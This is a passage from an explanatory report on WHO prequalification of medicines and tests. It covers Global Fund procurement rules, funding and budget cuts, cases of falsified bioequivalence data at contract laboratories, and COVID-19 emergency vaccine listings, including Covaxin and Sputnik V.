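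A few partial figures exist. WHO received 26 applications for diagnostic tests in 2025 and listed 13 tests, but many of those 13 must have come from earlier years' applications. The trade publication Citeline, in *New ePortal To Simplify Processing & Tracking Of WHO Prequalification Applications*, put the total at more than 1,000 applications in a year, apparently 2022, probably including changes to products already on the list. WHO's *Prequalification Pipeline* shows the medicines currently being assessed. If a medicine disappears from that page without being prequalified, a reader cannot tell whether WHO refused it or the company gave up.

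### What the Global Fund will pay for

The Global Fund's *Invitation to Manufacturers* (2026) sets out the current rule for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria medicines. A programme may buy one with the Fund's money only if it complies with the regulations of the country where people will use it, and if at least one of these is also true:

- WHO has prequalified it.
- A "stringent regulatory authority" has authorised it for marketing in its own country, or it has cleared one of three special Canadian, EU or US procedures.
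- A "WHO Listed Authority", meaning a national regulator that WHO has evaluated and found to perform well, has authorised it.
- The Fund's Expert Review Panel has reviewed it and permitted its use for a limited time.

The stringent authorities are those that belonged to an international group of drug regulators, or had certain formal links with it, before 23 October 2015. They include the regulators of the United States, the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Canada and Australia. The panel is a stopgap for medicines with at most one supplier that qualifies by the other routes. A manufacturer can normally use it only after applying to WHO or to one of the recognised regulators.

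A company whose product has US or EU approval can therefore sell it to the Global Fund without applying to WHO. Even Indian generics companies can do this, because the Fund accepts "tentative approval" from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA gives this to generics that meet its standards but that patents keep off the American market. WHO has the most leverage over products that none of these regulators is likely to assess, such as a malaria drug with no real market in rich countries.

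This outside option does less damage to WHO prequalification than an American mining permit does to the Seabed Authority, because the buyer decides which approvals count. A manufacturer that bypasses WHO still cannot escape a demanding review by finding a lenient government. The Fund does not accept a registration "for export only", which a regulator might grant with less care because its own citizens would never take the medicine.

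WHO also has some control over which regulators compete with it. Aidspan's *Global Fund Board approved Quality Assurance Policy Updates* (2023) reported that the Fund's board added the Listed Authorities to the rule in November 2023. WHO decides which regulators qualify, and by the end of 2025 it had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia's. Each new listing gives manufacturers another alternative to prequalification. WHO accepts this because it regards prequalification as a temporary programme that countries will need less as their own regulators improve.

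### What is left for national regulators to decide

A listed product still needs national authorisation, which can be slow. Rethink Priorities gave two years as a conservative estimate.

Since 2013 WHO has offered regulators a quicker way to register products. Under its Collaborative Registration Procedure, they work from WHO's full reports and aim to decide within 90 days. By December 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the scheme for prequalified medicines and vaccines. They registered 115 of these products that year, counting each country's approval separately.

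The regulators can still be slow to register a product, or refuse to. Only 53% of registrations of prequalified products met the 90-day target in 2025, down from 69% in 2024. A parallel scheme lets regulators rely on a strict foreign regulator's assessment instead of WHO's, which can be very fast when a government is keen. Zambia approved lenacapavir in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18.

### Evidence on price, competition and quality

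Supporters say that prequalification saves far more than it costs, because buyers who can trust generics can make more companies compete for their orders. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which negotiates medicine prices for poorer countries, estimated that savings on standard HIV treatment were 200 times the programme's cost in 2004 and 170 times in 2009 ('t Hoen et al., 2014). An outside assessment that WHO (2019) commissioned covered the programme more broadly and estimated savings of 30 to 40 times its cost. If the budget is $30 million to $40 million a year, as Rethink Priorities estimates, that would mean annual savings of roughly $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion.

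These ratios probably overstate what WHO achieved by itself. They include savings from competition as a benefit of its work, but HIV drug prices also fell because donors placed very large orders and some patent holders allowed copies. Some of the same generics would presumably have reached donors through the FDA if WHO had not assessed them. Neither estimate is based on a comparison with similar medicines that WHO's program did not cover. The 2019 assessment also drew on many interviews, and its disclaimer says WHO may not have verified what interviewees said.

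There is better evidence that the programme has widened the range of suppliers. According to WHO, manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries now make over 40% of prequalified medicines and half of prequalified vaccines. In 2025 WHO listed a second generic version of a drug for resistant tuberculosis and the first generic contraceptive that women can inject themselves.

Prequalification's effect on quality is less certain. The 2019 assessment credited it with enabling donors to spend $3.5 billion on safe and effective products, but that figure is the total buyers spent on listed products and doesn't measure their quality. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test samples of listed and unlisted medicines from the same markets.

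### Where buyers' money runs out

Prequalification gives WHO little influence over medicines that donors do not buy. Rethink Priorities estimated that it covers only about 10% of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. Under the Global Fund's (2010) policy, medicines for anything other than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria only had to meet the standards of the country where people would use them. A company that sells blood-pressure tablets through private pharmacies in Kenya needs Kenya's approval, but its customers are unlikely to ask about WHO prequalification.

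Even some donor-funded markets are too small to support WHO's prequalification fees. WHO will consider waiving the annual fee for products that earn little profit, and most of the 43 medicines it lists as candidates for a waiver treat tuberculosis.

The programme also depends on a few funders. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that about half of the programme's money came from Unitaid, a global health agency, about 20% from the Gates Foundation and 30% from manufacturers' fees. Unitaid restricts its grants to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so WHO cannot move this money to diseases that need it more.

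WHO has tried to depend less on donors. *WHO to Add $20m in Industry Fees to Keep Prequalification Program Sustainable* (Brennan, 2016) reported a plan to raise an extra $20 million a year from industry, and WHO hoped that fees would cover at least half the cost of the main programmes. All its prequalification fees since 2017 have totalled $144 million, about $16 million a year. Some manufacturers paid late, in part or not at all.

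### Aid cuts and the American withdrawal

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and it left a year later. The department that runs prequalification did not name the American government among the contributors it thanked for 2025, so the withdrawal probably hurt prequalification mainly through WHO's general budget. In May 2025, member states cut the budget of every WHO department, although they also agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%. The prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff. For comparison, Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that 55 to 65 people worked on prequalification's product teams, which are only part of the department.

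The programme's results for 2025 were mixed. WHO listed a third fewer medicines than in 2024, but it met its 270-day limit for 91% of full medicine assessments, up from 76%. It did worse on vaccines, where it met its time limit for none of the abridged assessments, compared with 80% in 2024. When manufacturers reported changes to listed vaccines, WHO sent a first response on time in only 27% of cases. It is too early to say how much of this was due to the cuts, since a product listed in 2025 may have spent most of its assessment under the old budget.

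Cuts to donors' own budgets may matter more in the long run, because WHO's leverage comes from what donors buy. If the Global Fund buys fewer HIV drugs and governments buy more with their own tax revenue, the Fund's rule will not cover the governments' purchases. Many governments use WHO's list voluntarily, but a finance ministry short of money could choose a cheaper unlisted product. Despite the American withdrawal from WHO, the Global Fund still accepts FDA approvals, and WHO still counts the United States among its listed authorities.

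### Is it too slow and too expensive?

Complaints about cost go back at least to 2013, when WHO began charging fees to prequalify medicines. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Now Charging Fees For Drug Prequalification, Raising Access Fears* (2013) reported that the fees worried public health advocates, and that one leading group thought WHO's safeguards for access might not be enough. WHO replied that it could no longer rely on donors alone and was not trying to recover its full costs. Rethink Priorities later investigated whether the fees deterred manufacturers but could not tell.

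The Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC), which lobbies for medical research, has criticised how WHO's prequalification programme works. Its *Navigating complexity to improve global access* describes a heavy workload, made worse by the many small grants that staff have to administer. GHTC did give WHO some credit in its *WHO prequalification process scorecard*, noting that the programme met 45 of its 62 performance targets in 2023.

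To speed up prequalification, WHO is relying more on other regulators' work and running steps in parallel. It used to assess products only after its experts had recommended the treatment. It now does both at once for some products, which Stahl said could save 6 to 12 months or more. This should help with new treatments, but not with ordinary generics of medicines that WHO already recommends. For those, better dossiers would probably save more time than faster assessment, since manufacturers cause most of the delay.

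The fees are likely to rise. WHO left them unchanged from 2017 to 2025, but *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* for medical devices lists a 10% increase in 2027, which would raise the fee for a full assessment from $18,700 to $20,570. WHO also plans a new "cost-recovery" system from January 2028. Higher fees would make the programme less dependent on Unitaid and the Gates Foundation. A large supplier of HIV drugs could easily afford them, but the maker of a rarely used tuberculosis drug might decide the listing was no longer worth the fee, and buyers of that drug may have few other suppliers.

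## How false test data is found and approval withdrawn

Buyers trust WHO's list because WHO checks the evidence for each product, but the manufacturer supplies most of that evidence. For a generic medicine, the most important evidence usually comes from a laboratory that the manufacturer has chosen and paid. Since 2004, inspectors have found false or unreliable data at several of these laboratories, sometimes years after regulators had approved medicines based on it.

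### What a generic medicine has to prove

A company that copies a medicine has to show that its copy is bioequivalent to the original, but does not repeat the large trials that showed the original works. In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the copy on one occasion and the original on another. Staff take blood samples at set times after each dose and measure how much of the drug each sample contains. The measurements form a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body clears it. The area under the curve is the volunteer's total exposure.

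Statisticians then estimate the ratio of exposure, generic to original, with a 90% confidence interval that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Under the usual rule, the whole interval must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Two studies can find the same ratio and still get different results:

| | Estimated ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 0.93 | 0.84–1.03 | Pass |
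| Study B | 0.93 | 0.78–1.11 | Fail |

Both studies suggest that the generic delivers 7% less of the drug. Study B fails because its data cannot rule out a shortfall of more than 20%. Its interval is about 1.7 times as wide as study A's on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of volunteers, so study B would need roughly three times as many as it had to match study A. An honest company would pay for the larger study or change the product, but a dishonest laboratory can get a pass more cheaply by altering a few volunteers' results.

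Genuine measurements can also mislead if a company reports only its successes. A doubtful product with a 20% chance of passing any one study has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. WHO's *Bioequivalence* therefore tells companies to list every study of the product, including pilot studies and failures, with a summary of each, though WHO still depends on the company to disclose the failures. WHO also asks for the invoice for the original medicine, as evidence that the company tested its copy against the genuine product.

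WHO's assessors can check from a file whether the study was well designed and the calculations are right, but a competent forgery passes both checks. The laboratory, known as a contract research organisation, also has a reason to please the manufacturer, which can hire a different laboratory for its next study.

### The HIV medicines of 2004

On 27 May 2004 WHO removed two HIV medicines made by the Indian company Cipla from its list. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO removes two AIDS medicines from prequalified products list* (2004), WHO had accepted Cipla's files as meeting international standards. Its inspectors later went to the contract laboratory and compared the files with the raw data, which did not prove bioequivalence. Aidsmap's *WHO removes Cipla AZT, 3TC products from prequalification list* noted that the studies were from 2001 and that few people heard about the removal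 until the New York Times reported it.

In August WHO removed three more HIV medicines, made by Ranbaxy, another Indian company. According to aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list*, WHO acted within about two weeks of visiting the laboratories and said it was now inspecting such laboratories routinely. WHO also sent a warning letter to all manufacturers, and some of them began to check their own contractors. Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list* reported that Ranbaxy withdrew its remaining seven HIV medicines in November and that Hetero, a third Indian company, withdrew six. That brought the total to 18 products in six months. The list had about 60 HIV medicines in August, according to a Reuters report that NATAP reproduced.

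The laboratories may not have been the only ones at fault. According to aidsmap, WHO described "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and those it had received, which suggests that some figures changed after they left the laboratory. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, later exposed wider fraud at the company by going to the FDA in 2005. In 2013 Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million to settle American criminal and civil cases.

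Ranbaxy could also seek approval elsewhere. In August 2004 it announced that it would apply to the FDA, whose approval would let the American government's AIDS programme buy its medicines. But it needed new bioequivalence studies for that application too, so it could not avoid them by going to the FDA.

### GVK, Semler and Synapse

The next big case began in May 2014, when inspectors from France's national regulator visited GVK Biosciences, a contract laboratory in Hyderabad, and found that staff had falsified volunteers' electrocardiograms (heart traces). The trade article *Data Integrity* reports that at least ten people took part in the falsification between 2008 and 2013. Four countries soon suspended 25 generic drugs, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio*.

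The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the EU on medicines, then reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines studied at the site. It cleared over 300 because other data supported them (EMA, *GVK Biosciences*, 2015) and recommended suspending more than 700 (Mezher, *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues*, 2015).

According to Chemistry World, GVK protested that the inspectors had found duplicate traces in only nine studies and that EMA had extrapolated to all of GVK's work. The traces came from volunteers' check-out examinations, so copying them would not have changed the blood measurements. These are reasonable objections to calling every study false, but EMA only had to decide whether it could still rely on the site's data. It had little reason to trust data from people who had forged a routine safety check for five years.

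WHO found a similar problem on a smaller scale at Quest Life Sciences in Chennai. Terry (2015) reported that WHO inspected Quest's study of a combined HIV tablet in October 2014 and then issued a public warning. The warning concerned falsified heart traces, according to NovaMedica's *Another Indian firm draws WHO notice on testing, manufacturing concerns*.

Staff at Semler Research in Bangalore tampered with blood samples. WHO inspected the company in January and December 2015, and the FDA did so in September, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *WHO says Semler Research manipulated data and warns repeat studies may needed* (2016). The FDA found that volunteers' samples had been swapped and manipulated, according to EMA's *Start of a review on the conduct of studies at Semler* (2016). WHO found manipulation in at least five studies and thought that several employees had worked together. Both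 bodies announced their findings in April 2016. WHO questioned studies supporting listed medicines from Mylan, Micro Labs, Lupin and Strides, and the FDA told companies to repeat their trials.

Synapse Labs, in Pune, had tested over 400 medicines for European companies. Critical inspection findings led EMA to open a review in July 2023, according to the trade article *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. EMA recommended suspending many of the medicines that December and confirmed this recommendation in March 2024, after some companies had asked for a re-examination. The FDA reached the same view of Synapse by analysing data in applications it already had. In June 2024 it announced that companies must repeat all Synapse's studies (FDA, 2024).

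When one regulator finds a bad laboratory, others can take a long time to act. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, did not ask companies to declare their affected products until March 2025, a year after EMA's final recommendation. Its *Bioequivalence studies performed by Contract Research Organisation* (2025) gave them three months to reply.

### Meril's photographs

The newest case concerns diagnostic tests rather than generic medicines. Meril Diagnostics, an Indian company, had four malaria and HIV tests on WHO's list and had applied to add three more. This time WHO's assessors became suspicious while reading the files, and inspectors visited Meril's factories from 14 to 16 October 2025.

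WHO's *Notice of Concern* (2025) reports that a camera's memory card showed staff had photographed the same test devices to document different experiments, and that the dates of some photographs did not match the claimed testing dates. It also says that two employees had signed 39 reports on Sunday, 7 January 2024, but Meril could not show that they had entered the building that day. A certificate for some syphilis samples was dated three days before Meril ordered them. Meril had also failed to tell WHO about a complaint from Mozambique of 38 false negative malaria results.

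WHO published its notice on 19 December 2025 and removed the four tests on 5 January 2026. It had acted much faster than regulators did in most of the earlier cases:

| Case | Who found it first | Products | Time to public action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipla, Ranbaxy and Hetero | WHO | 18 removed or withdrawn | About two weeks for Ranbaxy's first three |
| GVK | French regulator | Over 700 recommended for suspension | Eight months from inspection to EMA's recommendation |
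| Quest | WHO | One HIV medicine's study | Under nine months from inspection |
| Semler | WHO and the FDA, in separate inspections | Medicines from at least four companies | 15 months from WHO's first inspection |
| Synapse | European regulators | Over 400 reviewed | Five months from the start of EMA's review |
| Meril | WHO | Four removed | Nine weeks from inspection to WHO's notice |

Part of the difference is legal. WHO can change its own list, but EMA's recommendations need a binding decision from the European Commission, and companies can ask for a re-examination. EMA also had to sort through hundreds of medicines to find which had other supporting evidence.

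### How inspectors and statisticians find false data

The basic method is to compare the file with records made at the time of the tests. Inspectors look at the original output of laboratory instruments and check who was in the building. Laboratories normally get two months' notice of an inspection, which lasts three to five days (WHO, 2024). This gives a dishonest laboratory time to prepare, but it would have to change many old records consistently, and suppliers and clients hold some of the copies.

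Copied heart traces are easy to recognise once somebody looks for them, because even two recordings of the same person's heart differ slightly. The only innocent explanation for identical traces under different names is a filing error. At GVK, one person's results were used for several volunteers, according to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*.

Curves of drug concentration in blood over time can reveal forged data in the same way. People absorb and clear drugs at different rates, so two volunteers should not have nearly the same concentration at every sampling time. If they do, the laboratory may have used one person's blood for both. Pharma Focus Asia (2016) reported that WHO's inspectors found the manipulation at Semler by comparing the curves of particular pairs of volunteers.

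A computer can make such comparisons for every study a regulator receives, without anyone visiting the laboratory. But some genuine curves will look alike by chance. A study with 24 volunteers contains 276 pairs. If each pair independently had a one in 1,000 chance of looking suspiciously similar, about 24% of genuine studies would contain at least one such pair. Regulators can set a stricter threshold, or look for the same pattern across many studies from one laboratory, as the FDA could with Synapse. A forger who knows the method can add random variation to the copied results, so screening works best for choosing which laboratories to inspect.

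### From a warning to removal

WHO cannot fine or prosecute anyone for false data. Its usual first step is a notice of concern, which lists what the inspectors found and what the company must fix. According to WHO's *What We Do*, a company can also get one for refusing an inspection or failing to answer a report on time. WHO publishes the notice immediately if inspectors find deliberate falsification, and keeps it online until it has verified the company's corrections.

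When serious concerns arise, WHO can issue a notice of suspension, reject the company's pending applications and have batches recalled. It can also delist the product, and the company then has to satisfy WHO again before the product can return to the list.

A company can challenge the findings, which takes time. In June 2024 WHO inspected a French laboratory that tests the quality of medicines, and in September it found that the laboratory did not meet its standards. The laboratory appealed, and an independent committee upheld the finding on 2 January 2025. WHO delisted it 11 days later, according to WHO's *Notice of Delisting*. That case involved poor compliance rather than alleged fraud, but an honest laboratory mistakenly accused of fraud needs the same right to appeal.

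Removal matters because funders and national regulators act on it. The Global Fund sent buyers a notice about Meril, and Nigeria's regulator, NAFDAC, issued an alert about Meril tests it had registered itself (*Alert on Notice of Concern issued by WHO for Meril Diagnostics*, 2026).

### When patients need the product

Taking a medicine off the list can hurt the patients that WHO wants to protect. In mid-2004 only 440,000 people in developing countries were receiving HIV medicines, and WHO hoped to reach three million by the end of 2005. One of the Cipla medicines was a common part of their treatment. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, put its supplies on hold and used other listed products, but some projects had already bought large quantities.

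WHO advised patients to switch to another listed medicine if they could get one, and otherwise to keep taking the delisted one. It considered stopping treatment riskier than taking a medicine of proven quality whose bioequivalence was in doubt. Aidsmap's *WHO issues guidance on what to do about delisted ARVs* quotes WHO spokeswoman Daniela Bagozzi as saying, "At the moment we don't know whether they are bioequivalent or not." WHO also advised against switching to unlisted medicines, whose quality it had not checked.

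New studies took months. Clayden reported that WHO reinstated both Cipla medicines on 30 November, six months after removing them, although aidsmap had reported that one was back on the list in July. Seven Ranbaxy medicines returned to the list the following year.

EMA made a similar compromise in its GVK decision. A medicine that a national regulator considered critical for patients could stay on sale while the company took up to 12 months to produce new data.

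WHO (2026) let national regulators and users decide whether to keep using Meril's malaria tests, but urged them to switch if they had an alternative. It said clinics without one could ask WHO to check their stock, and should tell patients who tested negative to come back if they got worse. The advice is sensible, but it adds work for clinics that may already be short of staff.

### What the cases say about applicants' evidence

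Critics and supporters of WHO drew opposite lessons from the 2004 removals. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, called for a review of the whole prequalification process. Gregg Gonsalves, an AIDS activist, told aidsmap that the removals showed the process was finding irregularities and dealing with them. Gonsalves was right about the inspections, but the removals also showed that reviewing files had not been enough. GVK's forgeries, too, went on for at least five years while regulators approved medicines it had tested.

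Nobody knows how many false studies remain undetected. More inspections would help find them, since WHO visits few of the sites that run bioequivalence studies. EMA found no evidence that the GVK medicines had harmed anyone or failed to work. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because if a patient absorbs slightly too little of a drug and gets worse, a doctor will probably blame the disease or missed doses.

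Independent product tests and inspections can check different things. A laboratory in the Philippines tested 29 lots of Meril's malaria tests over about a year and reported no failures, yet WHO still removed the tests. The lots may have worked well when tested, but that does not validate Meril's other records or guarantee that the next lot will work. A laboratory also cannot establish a medicine's bioequivalence in people just by analysing the tablets.

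Punishing the manufacturer for a laboratory's fraud gives manufacturers a reason to check the laboratories they hire, as Ranbaxy and Hetero did after WHO's warning. WHO could go further by choosing the laboratory itself and having the manufacturer pay. That would weaken the laboratory's incentive to please the manufacturer, but WHO would then be judging results from a laboratory it had picked.

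## Emergency approval of COVID-19 vaccines and its politics

WHO normally prequalifies a vaccine only after a national regulator has licensed it. In an epidemic, many people could die during that wait, so WHO has a separate procedure for unlicensed products, called Emergency Use Listing. Between December 2020 and January 2024, it listed 13 COVID-19 vaccines this way, counting the Indian and European versions of the same vaccine separately. It suspended UN supply of an Indian vaccine after listing it, and never reached a decision on Russia's Sputnik V.

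### A procedure built after Ebola

WHO created the first version of the procedure in response to the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16. According to its *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022), WHO received two applications for Ebola vaccines and listed neither. It listed seven of the 25 Ebola tests submitted and three of the 33 Zika tests. Many applicants had sent poor data, and WHO lacked international standards for judging the tests.

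WHO revised the procedure after a consultation in May 2017. It planned to do most of the work before an emergency so that its experts could decide quickly during one. This was impossible for COVID-19, because developers started work on vaccines only after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020.

A product normally has to meet four conditions before WHO will assess it:

- The disease is serious or life-threatening and could cause an outbreak, and there is a good reason to consider the product, such as the lack of a licensed one.
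- Existing vaccines or medicines have not eradicated the disease or prevented outbreaks.
- The manufacturer meets the usual standards for making the product.
- The company promises to finish developing the product and then apply for ordinary prequalification. The remaining trials must already be under way.

WHO may assess a product that doesn't meet one of these conditions if the company can justify the exception. The procedure allows less certainty about whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but WHO (2022) told manufacturers that every factory had to meet the same standards under either procedure.

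### Rolling review and the home regulator

A company can send WHO its data in batches as trials produce them, which regulators call a rolling submission. One group of experts reviews the data and sends questions to the company through WHO's staff. A second group weighs the benefits against the risks and makes a recommendation to WHO, which decides. The experts must declare conflicts of interest and may not take instructions from any government. The first review of an application that arrives during an emergency should take about a month, but missing data can make the whole process much longer.

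WHO also depends on the vaccine's home regulator, the national or regional authority that oversees it. If WHO trusts that regulator's work, it can shorten its own review. It did this for Moderna's vaccine, relying on EMA (WHO, 2021). Review time depended partly on whether a strict regulator had approved the vaccine for emergency use, and partly on the manufacturer's history with prequalification (WHO, 2020). A large company with European approval therefore had an advantage before WHO looked at its data.

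A listing generally lasts 12 months, after which WHO reassesses it and may extend it. As with prequalification, the company must report significant changes, and WHO can restrict or revoke the listing. A company that disagrees with a decision can complain to the department's director and then to WHO's Director-General, whose ruling is final.

### The vaccines WHO listed

The dates below come from tables by WHO (2023) and WHO (2024).

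| Vaccine | Home regulator | Listed | Wait, where known, and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | EU | 31 December 2020 | – |
| AstraZeneca, made in India (Covishield) | India | 15 February 2021 | Delisted 21 March 2024 |
| Johnson & Johnson | EU | 12 March 2021 | – |
| AstraZeneca, European version | EU | 16 April 2021 | Delisted 21 March 2024 |
| Moderna | EU | 30 April 2021 | – |
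| Sinopharm (Beijing) | China | 7 May 2021 | 127 days after Chinese approval |
| Sinovac | China | 1 June 2021 | 115 days after Chinese approval |
| Covaxin | India | 3 November 2021 | 198 days after the company applied; delisted 26 April 2024 |
| Novavax, made in India (Covovax) | India | 17 December 2021 | – |
| Novavax, European version (Nuvaxovid) | EU | 20 December 2021 | Within about a day of EMA's approval |
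| CanSino | China | 19 May 2022 | – |
| SKYCovione | South Korea | 16 June 2023 | Delisted 16 May 2024 |
| Corbevax | India | 15 January 2024 | – |

The waits are not directly comparable, because some are measured from a national approval and others from the application to WHO. Nuvaxovid's wait is short because WHO had planned to finish its assessment as soon as EMA issued its recommendation, as IOL's *WHO lists ninth Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use* reported.

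### What a listing was worth

A listing mattered most for access to COVAX, an international scheme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for countries with little bargaining power. COVAX would finance and supply only listed vaccines, according to a WHO announcement reproduced by DCVMN (2021), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries. Governments could also use a listing to speed up their own approval, which especially helped those whose regulators could not assess a new vaccine by themselves.

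Listing could also help vaccinated people travel. Virgin Radio Dubai (2021) reported that WHO's listing of Covaxin might lead other countries to accept the vaccine, which millions of Indians had received. But Australia and Oman had recognised Covaxin for travel shortly before WHO listed it, so governments did not have to wait for WHO.

Governments did not have to wait for WHO to list a vaccine before using it. Before WHO listed them, 45 countries or territories had authorised Sinopharm's vaccine and 32 had authorised Sinovac's. Sputnik V was in use in 45 countries by October 2021, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO set to restart Sputnik COVID vaccine analysis* (2021). WHO could keep a vaccine out of COVAX but could not stop a government from buying it directly.

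### What WHO's experts thought of the Chinese vaccines

A separate committee, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), advises WHO on who should receive a vaccine. Before SAGE met on 29 April 2021, its working group rated its confidence in the evidence for the two Chinese vaccines then under review:

| Finding | Sinopharm | Sinovac |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents COVID-19 in adults under 60 | High | High |
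| Low risk of serious side effects in adults under 60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prevents COVID-19 in people aged 60 and over | Low | Moderate |
| Low risk of serious side effects in people aged 60 and over | Very low | Low |
| Prevents COVID-19 in people with other illnesses | Very low | Moderate |
| Low risk of serious side effects in people with other illnesses | Very low | Low |

The low ratings reflected missing data rather than signs of harm. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) of Sinopharm's vaccine reports a trial in which 21 vaccinated people caught COVID-19, compared with 95 in an equally large placebo group, for an efficacy of 78%. But only 415 of the roughly 27,500 participants were 60 or older, and none of them caught the disease, so the trial could not show whether the vaccine protected older people.

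Sinovac's Brazilian trial had a similar weakness. Among participants aged 60 and over, two people in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group fell ill, far too few to estimate efficacy. The working group had more confidence in this vaccine partly because of a study of 10.5 million people in Chile, which found that the vaccine also protected older people.

Sinovac's results also varied widely between countries. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) puts the vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic disease at 51% in Brazil, 65% in Indonesia and 84% in Turkey. The Brazilian trial studied health workers who treated COVID-19 patients, and the three trials used different definitions of a case, so the vaccine did not necessarily work better in Turkey.

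WHO recommended both vaccines for adults without an upper age limit. For Sinopharm's, it relied on antibody data and early results from Bahrain, where researchers estimated that the vaccine was 91% effective in people aged 60 and over. The decision was risky, but making older people wait for a better trial would also have been dangerous, because the risk of dying from COVID-19 rises steeply with age.

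### Covaxin's long review and suspended supply

Bharat Biotech, the Indian maker of Covaxin, applied to WHO on 19 April 2021. On 26 October WHO's advisory group asked for "additional clarifications" before its final assessment, according to The Hindu (2021). The group met again on 3 November, and WHO listed the vaccine that day. The group found that the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks, according to a WHO announcement in EATG's *WHO issues emergency use listing for eighth COVID-19 vaccine*.

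WHO inspected Bharat Biotech from 14 to 22 March 2022 and found deficiencies in its manufacturing. On 2 April it confirmed that it had suspended supply through UN agencies. WHO's *Suspension of supply of COVID-19 vaccine (COVAXIN®)* (2022) nevertheless described the vaccine as effective, with no safety concerns. The company promised to correct the problems and said it would stop producing the vaccine for export in the meantime.

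WHO told The Wire Science (2022) that Bharat Biotech had changed parts of its manufacturing process after the listing without submitting the changes to India's regulator or WHO for evaluation. WHO refused to give further details, citing confidentiality. A day before the suspension, the company had announced that it was slowing production because demand was falling and its factories needed upgrades that the pandemic had delayed.

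Neeta Sanghi, an expert on pharmaceutical supply chains, told The Wire Science that suspending a safe and effective vaccine did not seem logical. The suspension makes more sense if WHO's reassurance was about doses people had already received. Good results from those doses cannot show that later batches, made by a process nobody outside the company has reviewed, will be equally good. Sanghi's call for WHO to publish the necessary details is harder to answer, because governments had to decide whether to keep using Covaxin without knowing what the inspectors had found.

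The practical effect on supply is unclear. Unnamed sources told an Indian news agency that the suspension would not hurt Bharat Biotech because the company was not supplying COVAX. WHO's August 2023 table still listed the supply as suspended, and WHO delisted the vaccine in April 2024.

### Why WHO never listed Sputnik V

Russia applied for a Sputnik V listing in February 2021, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. By late March WHO was reviewing the first batches of data and expecting more. Its inspectors visited the four factories named in the application.

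The visit to a factory in Ufa, from 31 May to 4 June, went badly. WHO's *Summary Report of Preliminary Inspection Findings* (2021) lists six areas of concern:

- the integrity of data and test results from microbiological and environmental monitoring
- monitoring of the sterile areas where workers filled the vials
- the ability to trace batches and their ingredients
- protection against cross-contamination
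- filling lines and the protective clothing of workers who used them
- proof that the sterile filters worked

WHO stressed that these findings applied only to the Ufa factory and its batches. The factory's owner replied with a list of corrections and invited WHO to inspect again, according to Lincoln Daily News' *WHO cites concerns about Russian Sputnik V plant, which says issues resolved*.

The review then stopped for several months. In October a WHO official, Mariangela Simao, attributed this to "the lack of some legal procedures". Russia's health minister, Mikhail Murashko, said the obstacles were gone and only paperwork remained. WHO replied that it was still assessing vaccine from different factories and would decide when it had all the data, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported.

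WHO announced on 12 November that it had restarted the process, but Kazinform reported that WHO was still waiting for the rest of the data and a last inspection. In August 2023, after the emergency had ended, WHO still listed the process in its table as "restarted", with a decision date "to be confirmed". WHO has since stopped accepting new applications or resubmissions for COVID-19 vaccines under the procedure, according to its *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*.

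### Was WHO biased against Russia?

Murashko's account implies that the delay had little to do with the vaccine itself. A stronger accusation would be that WHO held back a Russian vaccine for political reasons while it approved Western ones. WHO listed vaccines from Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Moderna before any Chinese vaccine, which makes this accusation somewhat plausible at first.

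The rest of the timeline makes it unlikely that WHO simply favored the West. WHO listed Sinopharm's vaccine one week after Moderna's. It listed the Indian version of AstraZeneca's vaccine two months before the European version, and the Indian version of Novavax's vaccine three days before the European one. Some Western applicants also failed to get a decision. For example, WHO began receiving data in July 2021 on a vaccine from the French company Sanofi, which was under EMA's oversight, and that application was still open two years later.

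The timing is also consistent with WHO's stated reasons. WHO published the Ufa findings in June 2021, before the review stopped, and the factory responded by describing corrections. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cannot explain gaps that WHO had identified the year before, though it may have made a final inspection harder to arrange.

A better argument is that the procedure favoured companies whose regulators WHO already trusted. Those companies could get a shorter review, and most of those regulators were in rich countries. This could put a sound Russian vaccine at a disadvantage even if everyone at WHO was impartial.

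WHO was also inconsistent about what it made public. It published preliminary findings on the Ufa factory before the manufacturers had commented on the draft reports, but refused to describe Covaxin's deficiencies when it suspended supply. The term "legal procedures" was also too vague for outsiders to judge whether Russia could easily have completed them. These choices don't show a political motive, but they made the accusation of one harder to disprove.

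WHO never formally refused Sputnik V, and the August 2023 table contains no refusals. Eight applications had reached the review stage without a decision, 17 more had not moved past an expression of interest, and companies had withdrawn three.

### Mpox and later changes

WHO has since used emergency listing mainly for diagnostic tests. In 2025, after 43 meetings and other consultations with manufacturers, it listed eight mpox tests, bringing the total to 12. Two COVID-19 vaccines and two COVID-19 tests also moved from emergency listing to full prequalification that year. These were the first tests to make that move.

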